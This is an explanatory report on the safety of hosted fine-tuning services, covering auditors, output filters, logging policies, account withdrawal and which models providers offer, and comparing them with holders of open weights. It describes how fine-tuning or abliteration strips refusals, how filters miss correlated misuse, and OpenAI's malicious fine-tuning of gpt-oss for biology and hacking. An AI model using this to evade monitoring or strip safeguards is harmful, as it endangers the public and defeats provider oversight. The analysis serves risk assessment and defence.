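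The study is too small to show how close the auditor is to that. One false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs is consistent with a true rate between nearly zero and about 5%, or between a handful and about 500 false alarms in this example. The supervised version had no false alarms, but with 100 audits its true rate could still be as high as 3%. The audits also covered only five jobs, chosen because they were hard to judge, so ordinary customers might trigger fewer alarms.

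To show that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, a provider would need to run about 3,000 audits of different harmless jobs without a false alarm. That is affordable at a few dollars per audit, and a large provider has already trained thousands of suitable models for its customers. But it would need to have kept the training files for those models, and Microsoft, for one, does not store customers' data for its safety checks.

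## Monitoring and withdrawing fine-tuned models in use

In the example of 10,000 jobs, four of the ten harmful copies passed the audit and went into use. The provider can still catch them because every request to a hosted copy passes through the provider's computers. It can filter requests and answers, keep logs, limit how much a customer sends, close the account or delete the model.

The provider also no longer has to guess what the customer wants, because it sees the customer's actual questions. Egler and colleagues left this kind of monitoring to future work, so their detection rates apply only to audits before release.

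### Filters that training cannot change

A filter is a classifier that checks the customer's request before the model answers it, or the answer before the customer receives it. It works like the classifiers that screen training data, and fine-tuning the model does not change the filter. If a fine-tuned model answered 90% of harmful requests and a filter blocked 90% of those answers, the customer would receive answers to 9% of the harmful requests.

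Researchers measured harmfulness rates from the answers they received through OpenAI's service, so the rates already reflect any filters OpenAI had in place. Any filters it used in 2023 did not stop fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo from answering most harmful requests in full.

Microsoft is the clearest about which models its filters cover. It checks requests and answers in real time, whether the models are "base or fine-tuned". Customers have some control over this check but none over the screening of training files. According to Microsoft, every customer can change the severity at which the filters act, but needs approval to turn them partly or fully off. Only organisations with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply.

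Google gives its customers more freedom. Gemini has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, customers can switch these filters off, and they are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. A company that tunes Gemini 2.5 Flash would therefore presumably have none of these filters active on its copy until it turned one on.

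It is less clear which protections remain when those filters are off. Google Cloud describes a separate layer that customers cannot change, but lists only child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text as its targets. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes permanent protections that also cover cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Tuning would leave these protections intact if they are separate classifiers but could weaken them if they come partly from the model's own training, and neither document specifies which is the case.

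Filtering only a model's answers, and not the requests sent to it, suits some honest customers better. A company that moderates a social network might send its fine-tuned model thousands of threats a day and receive only the word "keep" or "remove" for each. A filter on requests would block much of this work, but a filter on answers would let it through. Google's adjustable filters check only answers. They would still check the harmful text that a malicious customer wants, since that text is in the answers.

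### How well the filters work

Few published tests measure how well moderation tools work on answers from fine-tuned models. In a 2023 test by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3% of the answers from a harmful fine-tuned model. OpenAI tested the tool's 2024 replacement on public data, not on answers from customers' fine-tuned models.

Anthropic has built much stricter filters for its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that the question "What is protein?" had made the service switch to a less capable model, though Fable 5 answered it normally by the time the article appeared. According to the article, Fable 5 shares the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic decided in April not to release to the general public,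 and the newer filtering system catches harmful requests more reliably and costs much less to run than its predecessor. These filters protect Anthropic's own version of the model, so their record is weak evidence of how they would handle a customer's altered copy.

One odd refusal illustrates the drawback of a low threshold, though it does not give a false positive rate. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. A filter that caught 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

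False flags may be acceptable if a flag only blocks one answer, because an honest customer can rephrase the question, but they would be unacceptable if every flag closed an account. A provider can therefore use a low threshold for blocking answers and require more evidence before acting against a customer. Researchers have also shown that malicious customers can evade content filters, so an absence of flags does not prove that a fine-tuned model is harmless.

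### What the provider records

Evidence against a customer usually builds up over many requests, so it depends on which records the provider keeps. OpenAI logs all use of its API by default, including requests, answers and the results of its classifiers. Microsoft looks for signs of recurring abuse and may select a sample of a customer's requests and answers for review. Google's rules depend on the model and the contract, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

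| Provider | What it may keep for abuse monitoring | Who can avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests and answers, normally for up to 30 days | Customers that OpenAI approves for zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring |
| Microsoft | Flagged requests and answers, for human review | Customers that Microsoft approves for modified abuse monitoring |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Requests that classifiers find suspicious, for up to 90 days | Customers with a Master Agreement, by default |

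Google customers without a negotiated contract, called a Master Agreement, can also ask for an exception, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*. Customers with confidential data are the most likely to want these arrangements, and they often also have the best reasons to fine-tune a model.

Neither OpenAI nor Google sets out a separate rule for fine-tuned copies in use. OpenAI lists its retention rules by type of request, and customers send requests to a fine-tuned copy in the same way as to a standard model, so zero retention probably covers the copy's answers. It does not cover the fine-tuning job. OpenAI keeps the training file and the job's data until they are deleted, so it may be able to re-examine a file if something else later raises suspicion, unless the customer has already deleted it.

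A customer's choice of where to store its data can also reduce monitoring. OpenAI requires customers to get approval for reduced logging before storing data in Japan, Australia or several other places outside the United States. A company that stores its data in one of these places to comply with a data protection law might therefore end up with less monitoring without seeking it.

Even when logging is reduced, Microsoft may use automated systems, including language models, to scan requests and answers as they pass through. If these systems detect severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

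OpenAI can similarly withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models when that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must give written notice first, and may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. The notice gives a malicious customer time to stop, which may prevent further harm but makes the earlier conduct harder to prove.

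The most capable models have the strictest monitoring rules. Google logs every request and answer for models it classes as "Advanced AI", including Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT Astra, and customers may be unable to opt out. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which customers can tune, is not in that class.

### When the first flag arrives

Even a weak filter should eventually catch a customer who keeps asking harmful questions. Suppose it flags each harmful request with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n requests all go unflagged is

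(1 − p)ⁿ

If each request has a 5% chance of being flagged, the first flag comes after 20 requests on average, and there is a better than even chance that it comes by the fourteenth. The chance of 100 requests passing unflagged is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Someone planning a fraud that needs thousands of answers would almost certainly be flagged many times. At the 10.3% rate that Qi and colleagues measured, the first flag would come after about ten requests on average.

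Real flags are not independent, because the same classifier checks every request and has the same weaknesses each time. If it flags half of all harmful requests about one subject and none about any other, and one malicious customer in ten asks only about that subject, the average flag rate is still 5%. But the other nine would never be flagged, however many requests they made, and the tenth would be flagged almost at once. The chance that a malicious customer makes 100 requests without being flagged would be 90%, compared with 0.6% if flags were independent.

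This example is extreme, but milder cases err in the same direction. If each customer has a different flag probability q, the share who remain unflagged after n requests is the average of (1 − q)ⁿ. This function is convex in q, so its average is at least as high as its value at the average q. A provider that tests its filter on a mixture of harmful requests and reports a single detection rate will therefore tend to expect to catch customers sooner than it does.

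Honest customers also get flagged. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an honest company that sends 10,000 requests a day would get about ten flags a day, while a malicious customer who sent 100 harmful requests in total would get about five. Ranking customers by number of flags would put the honest company first. Microsoft therefore scores patterns of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated attempts to get around the safeguards raise the score.

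Misuse is also hard to trace when a company offers its fine-tuned copy to the public. If the copy receives 10,000 requests a day and ten are harmful, all from one user, the filter would on average flag one harmful request every two days and ten harmless ones every day. The provider might know only the company's account, so to find the user it would need the company's help or some way of telling the company's users apart.

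Some misuse appears only when requests are read together. Each question may be acceptable by itself, so no filter flags it, while the whole series describes a plan. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. OpenAI proposed a new system, Private Safety Processing, in which automated software looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a signal about the type of activity, and its staff cannot read the content unless the customer shares it. This could restore some of the monitoring that zero retention removes, but OpenAI designed it for its frontier models, and the announcement does not mention fine-tuned copies.

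### New accounts

Providers usually count flags per account, so a person who opens a new account starts again from zero. In the 5% example, a provider that closed an account at the first flag would have let through 19 requests on average, and the same person could then get about 19 more from the next account. To prevent this, the provider has to connect the two accounts through payment details, proof of identity or similar behaviour. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that are hard to see in a single interaction.

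Someone who loses access to a fine-tuned model needs a new copy as well as a new account, which means going through the screening, training and tests again. This takes more effort than opening an account to use a standard model, but a fine-tuning job with only a few examples costs very little. A provider that kept the original training file could recognise it if the person uploaded it again.

OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, so someone whose account it closes today cannot train another copy of their model under a newly created organisation. According to OpenAI, since July 2 an organisation has also been unable to create a fine-tuning job if it had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Other providers could partly prevent such retraining by offering fine-tuning only to customers with an established record, but this would turn away new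 businesses.

### Closing the account and deleting the copy

A provider does not usually close an account as soon as it finds abuse. Microsoft emails the customer and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, normally gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. If they do not, Microsoft may suspend or end their access. Google Cloud may also contact the customer first, and can suspend access to its AI platform or to all of its cloud services. Losing all cloud services could be serious for a company that keeps its website and records there, but could matter little to a person who opened the account only to misuse a model.

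Delaying suspension until the provider has investigated protects honest customers from a classifier's mistakes. A hospital that relied on a fine-tuned model could be badly hurt if the provider suddenly suspended the model because a patient had described self-harm. But a malicious customer could keep using its model during the investigation unless the provider limits the account's requests.

Closing the account may also leave a copy of the model in existence. Microsoft stores the model free of charge, separately from any deployment that makes it available for use, so deleting a deployment does not delete the model. A customer with the right permissions can also deploy the model under another subscription, or in another organisation's part of Microsoft's cloud. A provider that wants to withdraw a dangerous copy therefore has to delete the model and find every deployment made from it. It can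 do this because they all run on its own machines, but it has no such control over downloaded weights.

Withdrawing a fine-tuned model stops only future use. The customer keeps the training file and every answer already received. If those answers were enough to carry out a harmful plan, closing the account would prevent little. The customer could also use the file to train a downloaded model, though the result would have only that model's abilities.

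### Evidence of real misuse

Researchers made all the harmful copies described so far, either to test the services or to study how fine-tuning changes a model. Their work shows that customers have been able to get harmful answers from hosted copies, but not how often criminals have done so. Providers are best placed to find this out because they can connect a training file to the requests that followed it.

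Providers' reports about misuse are evidence about fine-tuning only if they identify the kind of model involved, since a gang that writes phishing emails with a standard chatbot has not exploited a fine-tuning service. A useful report would state how many fine-tuned copies were in use, how many the provider withdrew for abuse, and whether the customer had altered the model's refusals on purpose. It would also explain how the provider discovered each case, since cases found by a filter provide no information about the customers the filter missed.

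Police and victims could find some of those other cases, but they would rarely know which model wrote a fraudulent letter or a piece of malware. If they traced it to a hosted copy two months later, OpenAI would normally have deleted its ordinary logs, and it might never have logged a zero-retention customer's requests. A low number of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that misuse is rare.

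## Which models companies let customers fine-tune

Screening, audits and monitoring all begin after a customer has picked a model and prepared a file. Before that, a provider can decide which of its models to offer for fine-tuning, and to which customers. If it doesn't accept fine-tuning jobs for its best model, no customer can train the refusals out of that model, and the provider doesn't need a classifier to detect attempts. Honest customers can't fine-tune the model either.

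### From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5

In August 2023, OpenAI opened a fine-tuning service that replaced an older one. It shut down the older service on January 4, 2024, along with every model customers had trained on it, so they had to start again on the new service. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had used the new service to train hundreds of thousands of models.

OpenAI limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to selected researchers and customers, and did the work jointly with a few companies. Over several weeks, OpenAI and SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, fine-tuned GPT-4 on Korean conversations about telecoms. Customer satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. In a joint project, the provider knows the customer, the data and the purpose, which no automatic check can establish, but it could hardly run such projects with thousands of customers.

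Access widened most in August 2024, when OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced that every developer on a paid plan could fine-tune the model, at $25 per million training tokens. GPT-4o was then near the top of OpenAI's range, and the version developers could fine-tune was two weeks old. OpenAI seems to have closed fine-tuning access to GPT-4 itself around the same time. A customer in the forum thread *GPT-4-0613 is still listed as eligible for fine-tuning* pointed out that developers could no longer select that model or apply for access to it.

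In 2025 OpenAI began to set different eligibility rules for different models. Any paying customer could fine-tune GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, according to McKay's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. Only organisations that OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* called "verified" could use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, the first of the company's reasoning models that customers could train. For GPT-5, OpenAI chose which customers could take part. In October 2025, its *Introducing AgentKit* described a private beta of reinforcement fine-tuning with dozens of customers, ahead of a wider release.

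OpenAI never opened GPT-5 or its successors to the public for fine-tuning on its own service. When it announced the end of fine-tuning in May 2026, its supervised fine-tuning guide listed only the three GPT-4.1 models, and it told customers that it would add no new ones. Microsoft went a little further on its own service. That same month, it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to "gated GA" (gated general availability), which presumably means that customers still need approval.

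### Choosing the customers

Eligibility rules reduce the number of malicious jobs that later checks must catch. If an identity check at the service with 10,000 jobs, ten of them harmful, turned away nine of the ten malicious customers and half of the honest ones, one harmful job would remain among about 5,000. If Egler and colleagues' auditor catches 56.2% of harmful jobs, the identity check would lower the expected number of harmful copies that go into use from 4.4 to 0.44.

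The same rule makes the auditor's warnings less reliable. At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor would still flag about 50 honest customers. The provider would have half as many flagged jobs to review, but only one in 90 would be a real case, compared with one in 19 before. Nobody has published a figure for how many malicious customers such a rule keeps out, so the nine in ten used here is an assumption.

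OpenAI's rules of May and July 2026 require an earlier fine-tuning job and recent use of a fine-tuned model, which are weak evidence of trustworthiness. The rules would admit someone who trained a harmful copy in 2025 and still uses it every week, but exclude a hospital that applied for the first time in June.

### The end of OpenAI's service

As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI had not changed its published timetable, under which no customer can create a fine-tuning job after January 6, 2027. It is now much clearer how long finished fine-tuned models will last, and for most customers that is shorter than they had reason to expect.

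In the May email, quoted by a customer in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI promised not to turn off fine-tuned models until their base model was "deprecated". This confused people, because OpenAI also uses that word for a model that still works but has an announced shutdown date. Someone replying in the thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* took it to mean the actual shutdown, and OpenAI has since confirmed that fine-tuned models shut down on the same schedule as their base models.

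OpenAI was due to remove the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on October 23, 2026. GPT-5 and any fine-tuned versions of it will be shut down on December 11, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). The last to shut down are GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both, on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains a copy of GPT-4.1 on the final permitted day will have eight days to use it. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date, but it doesn't say whether this covers fine-tuned copies.

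Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the January 14 date only on October 14, three months ahead, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. The policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it. OpenAI did not invoke that exception or give any other reason for the short notice, so the exception is not evidence of a safety problem. The date had not changed by early December, when Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) listed it.

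OpenAI used to let customers keep using fine-tuned copies for longer. It planned to retire the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but said this would not affect the copies customers had trained from it. In October 2024 it stopped accepting training jobs for two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and scheduled their fine-tuned copies for removal two years later.

### The reason OpenAI gave

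OpenAI did not say in its public notice why it was ending self-serve fine-tuning, but it did in an email to developers. According to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was therefore seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The passages Sawers quotes do not mention misuse.

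Prices support OpenAI's argument about cost. At the 2024 launch, a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o cost $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI now recommends as a replacement, cost $0.10 and $0.50 in December 2026, according to TecAdmin. A thousand requests, each with a 200-token question and a 100-token answer, would have cost $2.25 on the fine-tuned copy. On Luna they would cost about $0.27, even with 2,000 tokens of instructions added to each request. Luna reasons before it answers by default, which would add to the bill. The comparison also somewhat overstates the savings, because a customer who cared most about cost would have fine-tuned a smaller model than GPT-4o.

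Demand for fine-tuning may not have dried up. In February 2026 Microsoft extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers. Hundreds of them had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog. In its 2025 guide for businesses, OpenAI had compared fine-tuning to a tailored suit. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss thinks the market has split, with a few companies that have their own machine learning teams training models more than ever, while everyone else has moved to better prompts and tools. Both Arize and Tessl, the company Sawers writes for, sell products for that second group.

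A customer in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power and expected fine-tuning to return once it had some to spare. This guess fits the stated reason better than a safety motive does. Microsoft widened access to GPT-5 in the same month, which would be odd if OpenAI had concluded that fine-tuning its newer models was too dangerous, though Microsoft may have made that decision independently.

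The motive for the closure matters to anyone who counts it as a safeguard, because a company that stopped offering fine-tuning when it became unprofitable could resume if it became profitable again. OpenAI has not committed to keeping its strongest models out of customers' training jobs.

### What the other companies offer

Microsoft, Google and Amazon still fine-tune closed models for customers after OpenAI's withdrawal. The table leaves out models with public weights, such as Llama 4 Scout, which Microsoft added to its fine-tuning service in 2025, according to *Announcing new fine-tuning models and techniques in Azure AI Foundry*.

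| Who runs the service | Model | Method | Who is eligible | Newer models from the same developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | Supervised, preference | Recently active customers, until January 6, 2027 | GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (2024) | Supervised | Current customers of these models | GPT-4.1 to GPT-6.2 |
| Microsoft | o4-mini (April 2025) | Reinforcement | Customers in 13 or more regions | GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 |
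| Microsoft | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Reinforcement | Probably approved customers only | GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Supervised | Google Cloud customers | Gemini 3.8 Flash, among others |
| Amazon, for Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | Supervised | Amazon Bedrock customers | Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, among others |

The table's Microsoft entries come from the company's announcements between February and May 2026, including Microsoft (2026) on the regions for o4-mini, and the company may have retired some of the models since. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude to business customers, but did not name the versions. The table lists the two versions given in Google's and Anthropic's own documents, and either company may have added a newer one.

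The last column shows roughly how far each service's models are behind its developer's best. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* pointed developers to GPT-6.2 as the current model, about 19 months newer than GPT-4.1. Anthropic's gap is wider. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which is much more capable than Claude 3 Haiku, is due to retire in January 2027.

A developer that wants to withhold a model from fine-tuning has to bind every company that hosts it to the same restriction. By June 2026, OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service no longer offered GPT-4o, but Microsoft still let existing customers fine-tune it. Microsoft also announced in 2025 that it would keep fine-tuned models running after their base models retire.

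### What the gap does to the stakes

A copy of GPT-4.1 in late 2026 is far less useful to a malicious customer than a copy of GPT-4o was in autumn 2024, because newer models are now available for download. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes open-weight models as catching up with proprietary ones, but it relays an announcement by Crusoe, which fine-tunes open-weight models and gives customers the weights.

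The marginal risk of a fine-tuning service depends on how far the model offered is behind the company's best, which limits what the customer can get, and how far it is ahead of the best model anyone can download, which determines whether the customer gains anything. A company could offer a model two generations behind its best and still add risk if the best open model were three generations behind. When a company stops adding models to its list, as OpenAI has, the lead of its fine-tunable models over open ones shrinks every time someone releases a better open model.

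Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable in a particular field. Cosine, a software tools company, fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of engineers at work. Its system then solved 30.08% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of real programming tasks, against a previous best of 19.27%. OpenAI reported the result when it launched the service, so it had a reason to pick a flattering case, and part of the score may have come from the software around the model. But the lead was large enough that a provider shouldn't assume a fine-tuned copy has only the abilities it measured in the base model. Before offering a model for fine-tuning, a careful provider would train it in dangerous fields and test what it can then do.

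Withholding strong models from fine-tuning also loses the provider more business as the gap between its standard and fine-tunable models grows. Customers pay for fine-tuning to get better results than a standard model gives. Once the standard model is two years ahead, giving it a long prompt may work better than fine-tuning the old one, as OpenAI argued in its email. A provider has to keep the gap small for the service to be useful, but the risk is highest when the gap is small. Microsoft is trying to offer a useful service while limiting the risk by letting a short list of customers fine-tune GPT-5, a fairly recent model.

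### What customers lose

The training fee is rarely the largest loss. At $25 per million tokens, three passes over 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each would have cost $37.50 on GPT-4o. Customers usually spend far more on writing the examples, testing the fine-tuned copy and building a product around its behaviour. In the thread on the wind-down, customers complained of wasted money and computing time, and one asked what developers would still be able to do with the platform.

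Customers keep their training files and can try them elsewhere, but the same file will produce a different model. The new model needs its own tests, including whether it still refuses the requests it should. Moving to GPT-6 Luna without fine-tuning is simpler, though Digital Matters warns that because the model reasons before answering, it can respond more slowly and break older software that calls functions. For a company that uses a small fine-tuned model to sort thousands of messages an hour, the delay might matter more than the lower price.

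Zhan, Pelrine, Egler and their colleagues all ran experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. After January 14, nobody will be able to query the models they fine-tuned there or repeat the experiments on it. Researchers who had not used the service before May 2026 already cannot check those results themselves. They can still test Microsoft's or Google's safeguards, but those companies use different filters and thresholds, so the findings would not show whether OpenAI's safeguards had improved.

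## What only holders of the weights can do

OpenAI's customers lose their fine-tuned copies when the company retires the base models, but anyone who fine-tuned a downloaded Llama model can keep using their copy indefinitely. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe how people who have the weights can also disable any filter supplied with the model, change the model in any way, pass it on, and use it where no company can monitor them.

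The table compares holding a model's weights with fine-tuning the same model through a service like OpenAI's, which trains closed models and keeps the results on its own machines.

| Task | Holder of the weights | Customer of the service | Evidence about the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | Yes, cheaply | Almost fully, if the data pass screening | A fine-tuned GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 56 of 59 test requests |
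| Teach new dangerous knowledge | Yes, with the right data and enough computing power | Partly | Cosine raised GPT-4o's programming score, but screening should stop openly dangerous text |
| Train at any scale or with any method | Yes, within a budget | Partly | Customers choose among a few methods and settings, and the provider runs the training |
| Run without filters or logs | Yes | Partly | Google lets customers switch off some filters, and OpenAI approves some customers for zero data retention |
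| Share the altered model | Yes, as a file | Partly | Customers can let other people use the copy but cannot give them the file |
| Keep it for ever | Yes | Not at all | OpenAI removes fine-tuned copies when it retires their base models |

Removing refusals only releases knowledge that a model already has, whereas adding ability means teaching it something it could not do before.

### Removing refusals

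Having the weights adds little to what a fine-tuning service offers for removing refusals. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples greatly weakened the refusals of both a hosted model and a downloaded one. Only holders of the weights can use abliteration, which suppresses refusals by editing the weights directly and needs no training examples.

*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, gives a rough idea of what abliteration achieves. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them downloadable, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Overall, 57% were full refusals. Two of the models had been deliberately stripped of their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Those rates are in the same range as those of the hosted copies of GPT-3.5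 Turbo and GPT-4, although the requests and the grading differed. According to the article, abliteration is less predictable on the largest models and can make them worse at other tasks.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

The most thorough test of adding ability is in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its researchers fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

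A short first stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. With a little tuning of the settings, the model could keep its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

For biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included public biology question sets, OpenAI's internal ones, and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. They compared the trained model with three other downloadable models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that did not refuse.

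The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and did worse on the other three biology tests. It was generally the strongest downloadable model, but often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical know-how and slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols. It clearly beat the three other downloadable models on a new laboratory troubleshooting test, but so did gpt-oss before the malicious training. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with a web browser.

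Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above 20%, the researchers' estimate for human experts. The fine-tuned model still scored below experts at finding errors in protocols, where refusals were not the main obstacle, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

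The training barely improved the model's hacking. The researchers used 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, and held back the professional-level puzzles for testing. The score on those rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five larger simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon on a promising approach, and training on more puzzles did not fix these problems.

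According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI then published the weights.

The company was testing a model it wanted to release, but some of its choices made the result more cautious. It did not fine-tune the competing models, so it probably understated how capable they could become and overstated gpt-oss's lead. It also had better training software and internal data than most attackers would have. However, the training dataset was small and contained no examples of previously unknown software flaws, and the tools around the model were simple. Wallace and colleagues accept that a better-equipped attacker might get further.

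The conclusion also depends on the date, because the researchers compared gpt-oss with models available in the summer of 2025. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly stronger than the last, could eventually make dangerous abilities available to everyone. Downloadable models have since improved considerably. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. Removing the refusals from a model like K3 would make greater capabilities available than removing them from gpt-oss did.

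### What a customer could have done through a service

An outside customer could have repeated part of OpenAI's work without the weights. Removing the refusals would have been easiest, because supervised fine-tuning on a few examples has much the same effect as OpenAI's reinforcement learning. The customer's data would have had to pass screening, and any grader that rewarded harmful answers in reinforcement fine-tuning would have faced whatever checks the provider makes.

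Training in which the model uses a web browser or a command line is harder to repeat through a closed service. OpenAI's training services took a customer's data and ran algorithms that OpenAI had written, according to *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A customer could therefore copy the biology or hacking training only as far as OpenAI's algorithms let the model use tools during training. Some of the biology data is public, so anyone could upload it. Nobody outside OpenAI had the internal data, whether or not they had the weights.

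Wallace and colleagues also point out that a model can gain dangerous skills as a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work. Screening the training data for harmful text would do little to prevent this, because the text looks harmless, as subtly wrong advice about brakes does.

The main difference is that a fine-tuning provider would have records of the training data, the size of the bill and every question put to the finished model. Holders of the weights who rent computers also receive a bill, but the rental company does not normally inspect what they train or how they use the model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it could try each one 367 times. Someone with the weights could make those attempts privately, while a hosted customer would have to send every one through the provider's monitoring.

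Few developers publish tests of this kind. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading downloadable model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it maliciously before release. Thinking Machines Lab has since run similar tests on its first two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published in July 2026, reports that versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave no new help on weapons and hacking tasks and performed about as well as other downloadable models.

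The Inkling study is weaker evidence than OpenAI's. Inkling's developer describes training the models to comply, but not training them further in biology or hacking, so its test shows what the models already knew, not what an attacker could teach them. The developer's post also gives no scores. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release and found no meaningful increase in risk over existing downloadable models.

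### Teaching a model what its developer left out

If a developer removes dangerous material from the pre-training data, the model never learns it. Fine-tuning then has no hidden knowledge to release, so an attacker has to teach the model that material.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text that could help with biological weapons. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models protected only by later training. By contrast, the Llama-2 model that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned started answering half of all harmful requests after five updates to its weights. The experiments are not directly comparable, but they suggest that restoring missing knowledge takes far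 more fine-tuning than removing refusals.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to protein language models, which developers usually release for download. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and performance fell more in larger models.

How much this protects a model may depend on how the filtering is done. OpenAI also filtered harmful text, especially about dangerous biology, out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals in the same way from gpt-oss and o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that cut. The two models then did about equally well in biology, so the cut seems to have had little effect. *Deep Ignorance* also reports that a filtered model can still use dangerous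 knowledge if someone puts a relevant document in the prompt, a weakness that stricter filtering would not fix.

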